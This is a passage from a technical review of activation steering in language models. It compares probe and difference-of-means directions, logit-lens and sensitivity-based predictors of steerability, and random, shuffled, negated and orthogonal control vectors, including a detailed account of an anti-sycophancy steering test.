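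They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A direction can look more effective just because it disturbs the model more, so they compared all directions at the same level of side effects. They measured side effects by the KL divergence between the model's steered and unsteered predictions on unrelated sentences, which is 0 when the predictions are identical.

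In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ, while steering worked best closer to the difference of means, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker could also predict where steering would work best by assuming that only the part of the push along the difference of means changes behaviour. This supports the explanation in the two-number example, where the noise correction has no effect on later layers.

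Using the wrong direction weakens steering more in some cases than in others, though. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means (99–111% of its effect). An intermediate direction did 27–56% better than the difference of means, but when Sadeghi and Becker matched the probing texts to the steering texts, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. They computed their probes from the formula, and a probe trained in the usual way on a few thousand examples can point in a different direction.

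Some trained probes do steer well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tests whether steering can change which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B follows. The direction that separated the groups best was the difference of means multiplied by the inverse covariance, which Marks and Tegmark call the "IID mass-mean". Steering with it scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of success and caused refusals and repetition. But the average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, scored above 0.65 in six of eight tests. None of the four produced this effect alone. Averaging may have cancelled the noise corrections specific to each conflict and kept what the probes had in common.

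The difference of means does not always help either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model succeed more often, including a probe's weights, the difference of means and three trained adapters. None consistently changed the success rate on new questions. One adapter raised the reward during training but did no better than a random push on 12 held-out tasks. These tests are too small to rule out modest effects, but they suggest that noise correction is not the only obstacle to steering.

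### Alignment with the model's output

Adding even the exact difference of means will not make the model produce a word unless the rest of the model converts it into a higher score for that word. Billa therefore proposes predicting steerability with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activation. A layer's logit lens accuracy is the share of prompts for which this ranks the right answer first. Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to adjust the activation before the output step, and used the accuracies with and without this network to define three regimes.

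| Logit lens accuracy | Accuracy with the trained adjustment | Billa's interpretation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The concept is not yet there | No steering method works |
| Low | High | The concept is there but not aligned with the output | The difference of means fails, and nonlinear methods may work |
| High | High | The concept is aligned with the output | The difference of means works |

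The main test used 24 families of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood". Billa added the difference of means to prompts with one answer and measured how much the probability of the other answer rose. Across the families, the rank correlation between the best logit lens accuracy at any layer and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, logit lens accuracy reached 41% for continents, and steering raised the probability of the other answer by 0.198. For "ancient" and "modern", the accuracy and the steering effect were both zero.

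The lens also helped to choose which layer to steer. On five broader kinds of task in Gemma 2 2B, such as arithmetic and completing sequences, the lens was never right before layer 16, and steering at the middle layer, layer 13, had almost no effect. At layer 22, steering from "London" toward "Paris" made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". A linear probe's accuracy did not show this difference between layers, since it was above 93% at every layer. On sequences, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. On arithmetic, the probe's best layer happened to work nearly as well as the best layer for steering (0.113 against 0.130).

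Part of this correlation is built in. Billa predicts success from the score that the output step gives an answer token, then measures success as the probability of an answer token after the same step. In the last few layers, little computation remains, so adding a vector d changes the final scores by roughly the output step applied to d. A vector that the logit lens decodes as "Paris" must therefore make "Paris" more likely.

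Concepts for which both numbers are close to zero also raise the correlation. Among families with a logit lens accuracy above 10%, it falls to 0.50 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma 2 2B, but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Each of these figures uses only 9 to 14 families. Depth also contributes to the correlation, because both quantities rise toward the end of the network. Across layers in Gemma 2 2B, with the five broader tasks pooled, the rank correlation was 0.78 and the partial correlation controlling for depth was 0.51.

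Steering at middle layers failed even though half of the network remained and could have turned the push into the right answer. Steering also barely worked for parity (+0.006), although the lens reached 27% for "even" and "odd", because the difference of means pointed at thousands of other tokens more strongly than at "odd".

These results don't fully support Billa's interpretation of the regimes. A linear probe separates the answers at layers where the lens fails, so those layers are better described as "not aligned with the output" than as "nonlinearly encoded", which Billa also uses. The claim that no method can work before the concept appears is too strong, because replacing the first layer's activations with those from a different prompt would change the answer.

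The middle-layer result does not hold for every behaviour either. Sadeghi and Becker steered truthfulness and sentiment 44% of the way through their models, and Billa's own demonstration on refusals worked at the middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The function vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* also work where the logit lens cannot decode an answer. The logit lens seems most useful for facts that the model must express in its next word. Steering toward refusal can succeed in more ways, because later layers can still turn it into many different phrases.

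### How strongly later layers respond

The logit lens skips the remaining layers. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, include them by calculating how a small change in an activation alters every token's final score. For a small push, they show that

change in the concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the scores of plausible next tokens. Alignment is the correlation between those changes and membership in the set of words that express the concept, so it can be negative. Responsiveness depends only on the context and equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the current total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when q is one half and about 0.01 when q is 1 in 10,000, so with the other factors equal, the same push has about one-fiftieth of the effect in the second context.

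Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models' outputs were effectively sensitive to only 23 to 47 directions, or about 1% of the dimensions. The difference of means had 26.4% more capacity than the probe's direction. In ordinary web text, steering had an 84% smaller effect where capacity was low and a 95% smaller effect where responsiveness was low. Where alignment was low, steering could make the concept less likely.

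To test whether low capacity explains why probes steer badly, they trained new probes that could use only the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive. The median steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 17% in Llama 3.1 8B and by 118% in Gemma 2 9B, with the other two models in between. The probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe uses therefore helps with reading the concept but has little effect when used for steering. The new probes often matched the difference of means, which doesn't require calculating the output's sensitivity.

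Alignment is harder to fix because it depends on the context. The researchers calculated the best direction for a concept in one context and tried it in another, where it had at most 40% of the alignment of the best local direction, and less than 10% in early layers. A fixed steering vector is therefore a compromise between contexts. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in a preliminary note in *Circuits Updates*, also report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer the model. Shafran and Geva's factors all describe small pushes, and larger pushes can have quite different effects. For example, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers the model toward four different tasks at four different strengths.

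### Overlap with the computation that produces the answer

Steering can have a large effect and still be useless if it disrupts the model's reasoning instead of correcting it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, by Ming Liu, argues that this happens when steering is used to correct errors on medical exam questions.

Liu had Llama 3.1 8B answer each training question ten times. If at least six answers were right, Liu labelled any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens as "overthinking". More than 99% of wrong answers were that long, so the label effectively marks mistakes on questions the model usually gets right and isn't evidence that the model thought for too long.

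A probe on the last token of each wrong answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other". The difference is highly significant (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶) but small, and the probe detected only 34% of the overthinking errors. A second probe, which separated overthinking errors from correct answers, was 81.5% accurate. Liu used both kinds of signal to steer the model on 1,273 test questions, or 1,175 in some runs.

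| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Separate direction for each type of error | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| The same at five layers | −1.6 | 0.28 |
| Best result with vectors from the end of the prompt | +1.6 | 0.24 |
| Overthinking probe, moderate strength | +1.5 | 0.30 |
| Overthinking probe, double strength | −3.8 | 0.010 |
| Direction shared by all types of error | −12.1 | < 0.001 |
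| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 | 0.010 |
| Learned nonlinear adjustment | +2.8 | 0.025 |

Of the 29 configurations that added a fixed vector, seven significantly lowered accuracy and none significantly raised it, though Liu summarises the 29 as having roughly no effect. The configurations share questions and use related vectors, so they are far from independent tests, and each could easily miss a gain of two points. Still, the results make a large improvement from this kind of steering unlikely.

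Steering can change many answers even when its average effect is near zero. Steering with a separate direction for each type of error corrected about 142 answers and made about 144 correct answers wrong. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the model's output was slightly random. In three runs that Liu examined in full, 38–56% of answers changed, and the model increasingly favoured one answer letter.

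To explain the failure, Liu computed a "specificity ratio". For each of three types of error, Liu took the average activation for correct answers minus the average for that error. The ratio is the share of the resulting vector's squared length that is perpendicular to the average of the three vectors. It was 0.119 for overthinking, so the other 88% lies along a general "correct minus incorrect" direction. Pushing toward the "correct" end of that direction caused the 12.1-point drop.

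For comparison, Liu's refusal direction, which did steer refusals, had a ratio of 0.999. A random vector in a space of 4,096 dimensions would also score above 0.999, because it would almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to the errors' shared direction. The high ratio therefore shows only that refusal has little to do with medical errors, not that it is separate from everything else the model computes. Two directions are also too few to establish that the ratio predicts whether steering will work.

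The erasure experiment is better evidence of overlap. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on the full test and by 3.9 points on a subset of 300 questions. On the same subset, removing each of ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, and the largest drop was 2.0 points. The model's answers therefore depend on something along the overthinking direction in particular.

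Liu's main explanation for that dependence is that the error signal happens to share a direction with computations the model needs, so steering to correct the error also disrupts them. Liu considers another explanation equally consistent with the data: the direction is itself a necessary part of correct reasoning. The probe would then detect how that reasoning went, and there would be no separate error signal to correct. Both explanations predict that erasing the direction does harm.

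The learned adjustment is slight evidence that some correction is possible. Liu trained a small nonlinear network to move the activations of overthinking errors toward the average for correct answers. Unlike a fixed vector, the network can change each activation differently. It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%. This was one significant gain among dozens of interventions, and Liu doesn't report a comparison with an adjustment trained on shuffled labels, so the result needs repeating.

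The evidence for harmful overlap is also mainly from Llama. Liu found that none of nine configurations significantly helped or harmed Qwen 2.5 7B. Even the shared direction changed its accuracy by only +0.5 and +0.8 points, although the overthinking ratio was similarly low (0.152). Overlap may therefore explain why steering hurt Llama, but not why it failed in Qwen.

Other work suggests that steering can sometimes affect correctness. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered Qwen2 7B along a direction learned from 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. Accuracy differed by 9.1 points between a strong push toward "incorrect" and an equally strong push toward "correct". Random and orthogonal directions changed accuracy by less than one point. The direction therefore affects correctness, but some or all of the 9.1 points could come from one push making the model less accurate, which is much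 easier than correcting its mistakes.

### Later layers and the timing of the push

Later layers might also undo the change made by steering. The clearest evidence comes from an erasure experiment, in which BERT's later layers rebuilt most of the part-of-speech information that Elazar and colleagues had removed. Liu also cites work by McKenzie and colleagues identifying circuits that counteract steering. Showing that this explains a particular failure would require measuring the component along the steering direction at each later layer and finding that it shrinks. If the component persists and the output still doesn't change, the later layers are not responding to the change, as Shafran and Geva's results suggest we should expect for most directions.

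Billa's measurements are evidence against a simple version of compensation, in which early pushes fail because the remaining layers smooth them out. In Gemma 2 2B, tiny random pushes affected the output most at the layers where steering worked least. This is partly because activations are usually shorter in early layers, so a push of a given size is relatively larger there. Still, the remaining layers do not smooth out every early push. Pushing from "London" toward "Paris" at the middle layer left the model's continuations unchanged, so the remaining layers may still cancel the steering vector in particular, or it may have no effect on them.

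Timing is a separate problem for signals that develop while the model writes. Liu's probe was 71.6% accurate at the end of an answer, but a probe at the end of the question had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%, where guessing gives 50%. The better signal is therefore available only after the model has made its mistake. Steering lowered accuracy by 11 points when applied during the first half of the answer, and by 7 points when applied during the second half or throughout.

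Liu also tried steering only when a probe predicted that the answer would be wrong. On 300 questions, this avoided most of the damage but produced no significant improvement, with changes between −3.0 and +2.7 points. The probe was trained on the last tokens of finished answers. On unfinished answers, it put the chance of a correct answer below 50% for more than 93% of tokens, so it triggered steering almost all the time.

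The effect of steering depends on which token it is applied to, as well as when. Shafran and Geva gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and calculated the effect of pushing toward "green" at each position. The output was most sensitive to changes at the final token, but a push there had an alignment of only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green" seven tokens earlier, where the push had 3.2 times the effect. Steering only at the last token, as Walsh and Barkett did with wagers, can therefore miss the position where a push would work.

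### Using the vectors that the model itself writes

One way to avoid the mismatch between reading and steering is to take the steering vector from the model's weights. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Later layers have learned to use these vectors, and the vectors haven't been tilted to cancel noise as a probe's direction can be, so one might expect them to steer better.

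*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that, in tests on open-weight models, neuron vectors steered about as well as trained methods. That makes them attractive when a researcher has no labelled examples. But if steering failed mainly because researchers used reading directions, we would expect neuron vectors to do better than trained methods. A neuron normally adds its vector only in the contexts that activate it, whereas steering adds the vector in every context, including those where the later layers respond to it differently.

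## Random, orthogonal and shuffled directions as control conditions

A model may flag more hazards after someone adds the hazard vector for reasons that have little to do with the vector's direction. The model picks its words partly at random, adding any vector of that size might disturb it, and the prompts used to build the vector may have had something else in common. Testing premise 4, that the effect comes from v in particular, requires a comparison with a different vector.

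The choice of baseline can change which effect looks larger. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a vector chosen with a probe to steer stories by the open model OLMo toward or away from events labelled "social". A random vector of the same strength lowered the rate of social events by 6.6 points compared with no steering. As a result, steering toward social events had a larger effect than steering away when measured against the random vector (+23.7 points versus −17.8), but a smaller one when measured against no steering (+17.1 versus −24.4). The probe's vector clearly had an effect under either comparison, but the experiment used only one random vector, and another might have moved the rate differently.

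### What each control can rule out

| Control | What it holds fixed | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | Model and prompt | The model would have answered this way anyway | Whether any push would do the same |
| Random vector of equal length | Length of the push | Any push of that length has the effect | Directions partly aligned with v |
| Random vector in the main activation subspace | Length, and the dimensions in which activations vary most | Any push along those dimensions has the effect | Which direction among them matters |
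| Vector from shuffled labels | Examples, prompt format and recipe | The examples or the recipe produce the effect whatever the labels | How much of v survives the shuffle |
| Exact negation, −v | Length, and the line through v | The push disrupts the model in the same way in both directions | What property the line carries |
| Orthogonal vector | Length, with no component along v | A push that contains none of v has the effect | Directions partly aligned with v |
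| Positive control, a behaviour known to be steerable | The whole procedure | The method or the test cannot detect any effect | Whether it can detect a weaker one |

The random vector is the most common control, and it often has little effect, as Turner and colleagues observed in 2023. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) steers by rotating activations within a plane that contains the refusal direction. Rotating them within a random plane instead hardly changed refusals in five of six models. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), random directions had no systematic effect on how often Qwen3 4B declined to answer, though this control was run only once. Basu and colleagues also used random vectors in the triage study, and Liu used ten random erasures as the control for erasure.

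Exact negation is cheap, and it splits an effect into two parts. If E(+v) is the change after adding the vector and E(−v) the change after subtracting it, then

signed part = [E(+v) − E(−v)] / 2

shared part = [E(+v) + E(−v)] / 2

The signed part of an effect reverses when the vector is reversed, as it should if the direction controls the behavior. The shared part is the same for both signs, so it reflects general disruption. In Walsh and Barkett's experiment, wagers changed by a mean of +7.24 francs at strength +50 and +11.80 francs at strength −50. The signed part is therefore −2.3 francs and the shared part is +9.5 francs, so most of this small change did not depend on the sign of the vector.

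*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tests steering with both random vectors and negation. On Gemma 2 9B, random vectors of equal length left the overall score for explaining things by analogy at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. Subtracting the analogy vector on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered a related score from 3.22 to 2.41.

### Random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the target

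A random direction's cosine with the steering vector has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. This is because the squares of the random direction's cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and all the axes are equivalent, so each square averages 1/d. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives standard deviations of 0.016 to 0.020 for models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions. In Qwen3 14B, which has 5,120, the standard deviation is 0.014, so a cosine of 0.1 would be seven standard deviations from the mean.

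Drawing more random vectors gives a better estimate of the effect of nearly perpendicular directions, but it doesn't test any other kind. Five draws can be enough for a stable average, as they were in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), but no realistic number will include a vector that has a cosine of 0.3 with the steering vector. The rival explanations people worry about mostly involve directions like that. For instance, a vector meant to make a model truthful might instead make it disagree with the user, and the two directions are unlikely to be perpendicular in the examples that produced the vector.

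The geometry also helps explain why random vectors do so little. Shafran and Geva's models were effectively sensitive to about 1% of dimensions, and a random vector has about 1% of its squared length, or a tenth of its length, in those dimensions. A steering vector that lies mostly within them could have a larger effect than every random vector, even if it is unrelated to the intended behaviour.

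### Equal length is not an equal dose

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) measured how much the choice of random vector matters. They moved GPT-2 Small's activations at the sixth layer the same distance in different directions and recorded the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. Completely random directions changed the predictions less than directions computed as the difference between two simulated activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

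Comparisons with random directions have misled people about sparse autoencoders. Earlier work found that replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them changed predictions far more than moving the same distance in a random direction, which looked like a defect in the autoencoders. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used directions that resembled real variation in activations, most of the excess disappeared, though the result varied between layers.

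One remedy is to match controls by their side effects instead of by length, as Sadeghi and Becker did when they compared steering directions. On neutral prompts, which have nothing to do with the behaviour, the experimenter measures

κ = average over neutral prompts of KL(unsteered predictions ‖ steered predictions)

and then adjusts each control's strength until its κ equals that of the steering vector. For a small push of strength c along v,

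κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), vᵀFv is the variance of the changes that a push of length 1 makes to the scores of all possible next tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. If a push raises every score equally, the variance is zero and the predictions stay the same.

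Suppose vᵀFv is 5 for the steering vector and 0.05 for a random one. At length 1, κ is 2.5 for the steering vector and 0.025 for the random vector, a hundredfold difference. To reach κ = 0.1, the steering vector needs a length of 0.2 and the random vector needs a length of 2.

If a behaviour score s rises fastest along its gradient ∇s, a small push changes it by about c vᵀ∇s. Solving the formula for c and substituting gives

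change in s ≈ √(2κ) × vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, directions differ only in the fraction, which is the change in behaviour per unit of general disturbance. If vectors are matched by length instead, vᵀFv can still vary, so one vector can have a larger effect on behaviour just because it disturbs the model more.

The formulas hold only for small pushes, but experimenters can still match vectors at larger strengths by measuring κ directly as they adjust the strength. The match depends on the choice of neutral prompts, since two vectors that disturb encyclopedia text equally might disturb computer code quite differently. *FishBack* (2026) instead measures side effects on the same prompt, by leaving out the tokens that express the concept and comparing the model's relative probabilities for all the others.

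### An anti-sycophancy vector against 960 controls

In *STEERCHECK*, the most thorough test of this kind, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a CAA vector against sycophancy for layer 28 of Qwen3 14B. They measured how far it shifted the model's preference between two answers on 128 questions, in units of the model's token scores. They compared it with 320 completely random vectors, 320 random vectors within the eight dimensions in which activations vary most, and 320 vectors built from shuffled labels. They matched all of them at a κ between 0.09 and 0.11, measured over 16 tokens.

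To get a shuffled-label vector, they took the difference between the two activations in each training pair, flipped its sign at random and averaged the results. This keeps the examples and the method but removes any consistent link with the labels.

The researchers fixed their criteria in advance. CAA had to beat each family of controls at p < 0.01, after a correction for making three comparisons. If k of the B controls in a family do at least as well as CAA, then

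p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With B controls per family, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). The Holm correction multiplies the smallest of three p-values by 3, so no corrected p-value can be below 3/(B + 1). With 100 controls per family, that minimum is 0.0297, so even a perfect steering vector would fail a test that requires a corrected p-value below 0.01. Luo and colleagues discovered this after a first run with 100 controls. The test needs at least 300 controls per family, because 299 give a minimum of exactly 0.01. Their 320 controls give a minimum of 0.00935.

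CAA's mean effect was 4.23.

| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that matched or beat CAA | Corrected p | Result | Spread of cosines with CAA (SD) | Share with cosine above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 | pass | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random, main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 | pass | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.01558 | fail | 0.577 | 25.3% |

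CAA narrowly fails against shuffled labels. Its p-value of 0.0156 would pass at the usual threshold of 0.05, and CAA would have passed at 0.01 if only two of the shuffled vectors had matched it instead of four.

The spread of cosines for the second family shows that the CAA steering vector lies mostly within the eight main dimensions of variation. If it lay entirely within them, the standard deviation of the cosines would be 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured value is 0.338, so the part of the vector within those dimensions has about 95% of its full length. This makes the second family a much harder comparison than completely random vectors.

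A second criterion, the tail test, concerned the questions on which steering worked worst. Luo and colleagues took the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects, roughly the fifth percentile. For CAA it was −1.5, so on a few questions steering pushed the answer clearly the wrong way. CAA failed the tail test against all three families, so the complete test came out negative. If we undo the correction, the reported p-value implies that 310 of the 320 random vectors did at least as well. However, Luo and colleagues did not establish how strong an effect must be to pass the tail test, and a vector with large effects of both signs will tend to do badly on it even if those effects are specific to its direction. The tail result bears more on whether steering works across inputs (premise 6) than on premise 4.

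Random vectors also moved the answers in the intended direction, by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of CAA's effect. Compared only with no steering, a random vector would have looked modestly successful. Subtracting 1.12 from CAA's 4.23 does not isolate the specific part of its effect, because random vectors point each way equally often. Any signed effect cancels in their average, leaving general disruption. CAA's own negation had an effect of −3.90, so 4.07 of CAA's effect reverses with its sign and only 0.17 is common to both signs. The random vectors may disrupt these answers more than CAA does because they have to be longer to reach the same κ.

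### Why shuffled labels keep much of the direction

A vector built from shuffled labels can resemble the original, which seems odd. Suppose there are 100 training pairs, and the difference within each pair has a part of length 3 along a shared direction u and a part of length 4 that is unique to that pair and perpendicular to both u and the other pairs' unique parts. The average with the correct labels has a component of 3 along u, while the unique parts average to a vector of length only 4/√100 = 0.4.

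Randomly flipped signs rarely balance exactly. A typical split is 55 to 45, which leaves a component of 3 × 10/100 = 0.3 along u, while the peculiar parts still leave 0.4. The shuffled vector has a length of only 0.5, but its cosine with u is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Scaling it to the same length or the same κ as the real vector therefore restores most of the component along u that the shuffle removed. Using more pairs doesn't lower the typical cosine, because both parts shrink at the same rate.

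In general, the spread of the cosines is about

A = (typical component of a pair's difference along the average direction) / (typical length of a pair's difference)

where "typical" means the root mean square. In the example, A is 3/5. For the anti-sycophancy vector it is 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577. Luo and colleagues then simulated shuffles for 21 combinations of training set and layer, all from Qwen models, and found spreads between 0.44 and 0.92. They recommend reporting A and the cosines with any shuffled control, which takes only the saved activations.

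All four shuffled vectors that beat CAA had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the CAA vector, so they were close to being the same vector. The rank correlation between a vector's cosine with CAA and its effect was 0.94 for shuffled vectors, 0.84 for random vectors in the main subspace, and 0.16 for completely random vectors, whose cosines hardly vary. Across all 960 vectors, it was 0.79.

| Average cosine with CAA | Number of vectors | Mean effect | Share of CAA's effect |
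|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (CAA) | 1 | 4.23 | 100% |

The effect in the table rises steadily with the cosine and changes sign, which is good evidence that direction matters. But vectors more than 70 degrees away from the CAA direction have nearly three quarters of its effect, so the table is poor evidence that CAA found exactly the right direction.

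Part of that flatness comes from matching by κ. Suppose a control vector combines a small CAA component with a large component that has no effect on later layers. The large component adds nothing to κ, so the experimenter has to scale up the whole vector until its CAA component reaches full strength. The control would then have the full effect at any positive cosine with CAA. If the vectors were matched by length instead, a control with a cosine of 0.3 would probably have much less effect. The analysis is also observational, since the vectors differ in more than their cosines, and Luo and colleagues planned it only after seeing the main result.

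The shuffled test is still valid. If the two members of each pair are interchangeable apart from the labelled property, the p-value of 0.0156 has its usual meaning. But a failure is hard to interpret. If a shuffled vector that has a cosine of 0.9 with the steering direction outperforms it, that isn't evidence that the effect comes from somewhere else.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found the same pattern in a broader experiment covering seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj used separate examples to choose the layer and strength, then compared CAA with 20 controls of each kind at 109 settings. CAA shifted the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the average shift for every kind of control was close to zero.

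| Control | Settings at which CAA beat the 97.5th percentile of controls |
|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 96% |
| Random, matched by KL divergence | 84% |
| Shuffled labels, equal length | 72.5% |

The averages near zero are weak evidence that the shuffled vectors have little effect. A shuffled vector points toward the behaviour as often as away from it, so the average would be near zero even if each one had a strong effect. The percentiles take the spread into account, and by that measure the shuffled vectors are the hardest controls to beat. In Llama 3.1 8B, CAA beat them at only 53% of settings. Twenty controls is a small number for estimating a 97.5th percentile, and Raj treats these percentages as descriptive.

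### Checking that the test can be passed

Failing a test means little if no vector could pass it, so Luo and colleagues also tested vectors of known quality. They measured the gradient of the anti-sycophancy score and built vectors with a chosen cosine to it. Under a more lenient rule than the main one, vectors with a cosine of 0.20 beat all three families of controls, but those with 0.15 did not. CAA's cosine with the gradient was 0.154, so a vector built to be specific to the behaviour, and about as well aligned as CAA, would also have failed.

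They also ran positive controls, with 512 test items and 999 controls per family. One vector pushed the model to continue English text in French. A detoxification vector was a harder comparison.

| Model | Behaviour | Mean effect | Effect at roughly the 5th percentile | Complete test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | pass |
| Qwen3 14B | Detoxification | 1.12 | −0.29 | fail |
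| DeepSeek V2 Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.53 | pass |
| DeepSeek V2 Lite | Detoxification | 2.65 | 0.61 | pass |

Language passes in both models, consistent with Srivastav's success in steering it. In Qwen, even the weakest cases moved strongly toward French. But these experiments used a different shuffle, which flipped exactly 8 of every 16 pairs. In the worked example, an even split cancels the shared part completely and leaves a vector perpendicular to u. The control may therefore have been easier to beat for the French vectors than for the anti-sycophancy vector, and the French results show only that a vector can pass the complete test with this version of the shuffle. None of the three passes held up under a conservative check that allowed small departures from the assumption that the members of each pair are interchangeable.

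A steering vector can outperform every control direction and still not do what it was meant to do. Luo and colleagues wrote 64 pairs of prompts about the same facts, with a user who was wrong in one and right in the other. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering with an anti-sycophancy vector raised the score when the user was wrong, as intended. In three of the four, it also lowered the score by more than the permitted 0.10 when the user was right. This is what we would expect if the vector made the model oppose the user regardless of the facts. The paired prompts revealed this problem, which a comparison with a random vector could not have done.

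Human ratings of the models' written answers gave different results. In DeepSeek, steering raised the share of correct answers to mistaken users by 17 points without notably lowering it for users who were right. In Qwen, the gain was 2 points and could easily be noise. On 1,024 new questions, steering shifted the preference as intended only in Qwen, and it did not improve accuracy in any of three models. The alignment table comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the researchers think the most important open question is whether it holds elsewhere.

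### Replacing a vector and adding to it

The term "orthogonal control" refers to two different experiments. In the first, the experimenter replaces the steering vector v with a perpendicular vector w of the same length and adds αw to the activations. If the behaviour no longer changes, the original effect depended on v. In the second, the experimenter adds α(v + w). If the behaviour is the same as with v alone, other vectors besides v can produce it.

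These two results are compatible. If w doesn't influence later layers, replacing v with w removes the effect, while adding w to v leaves it unchanged. So if random vectors do little on their own, adding them to a steering vector should also do little.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, build a general argument on the second experiment. For a small push, the change in the token scores is αJv, where the matrix J contains the rate at which each score changes with each number in the activation. Suppose Jw = 0 for some vector w. Then

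J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

and v and v + w have the same effect on the output. Any multiple of w would do as well, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v, and no experiment that looks only at outputs can choose between them.

The algebra is correct, but it needs a w that J maps to zero, and J is different for every prompt. For the vectors to be equivalent in general, w would have to have no effect on later layers for any prompt. To support this, Venkatesh and Kurapath count the dimensions in which activations vary across 200 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, they find 57 to 63 out of 4,096 and treat the rest as having no effect. But the output can depend on a dimension even when activations don't vary along it. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, h₂ was 0 for every input, and the output still depended on it. The number of prompts also limits the count, because 200 activations, one per prompt,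 can vary around their average in at most 199 dimensions in any model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified that the dimensions without variation are the same as those without effect. Shafran and Geva's measurements of output sensitivity are better evidence that most directions have only a small effect.

In their main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B on five traits, such as formality and sentiment. They steered each model with v and with v + w, for ten random choices of w, and scored the text with classifiers. The average Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They count anything below 0.2 as negligible.

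However, w had a length of 1, while v was an unscaled difference of means. If v is much longer than 1, v + w is almost the same vector as v, so similar results are expected. In a further test, the researchers gave w the same length as v and measured how far each vector moved the token scores.

| Model and trait | Shift from adding v | Further shift from adding w |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 |
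| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 |

In Qwen, the perpendicular vector moved the scores about as much as the steering vector did, so it did affect later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that switching from v to v + w changed the scores less than switching from v to a random vector, with a ratio of 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. A ratio of about 0.71 would be expected if the model responded equally to every direction, because the second switch covers more distance. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as either is long, which gives a ratio of 1/√2.

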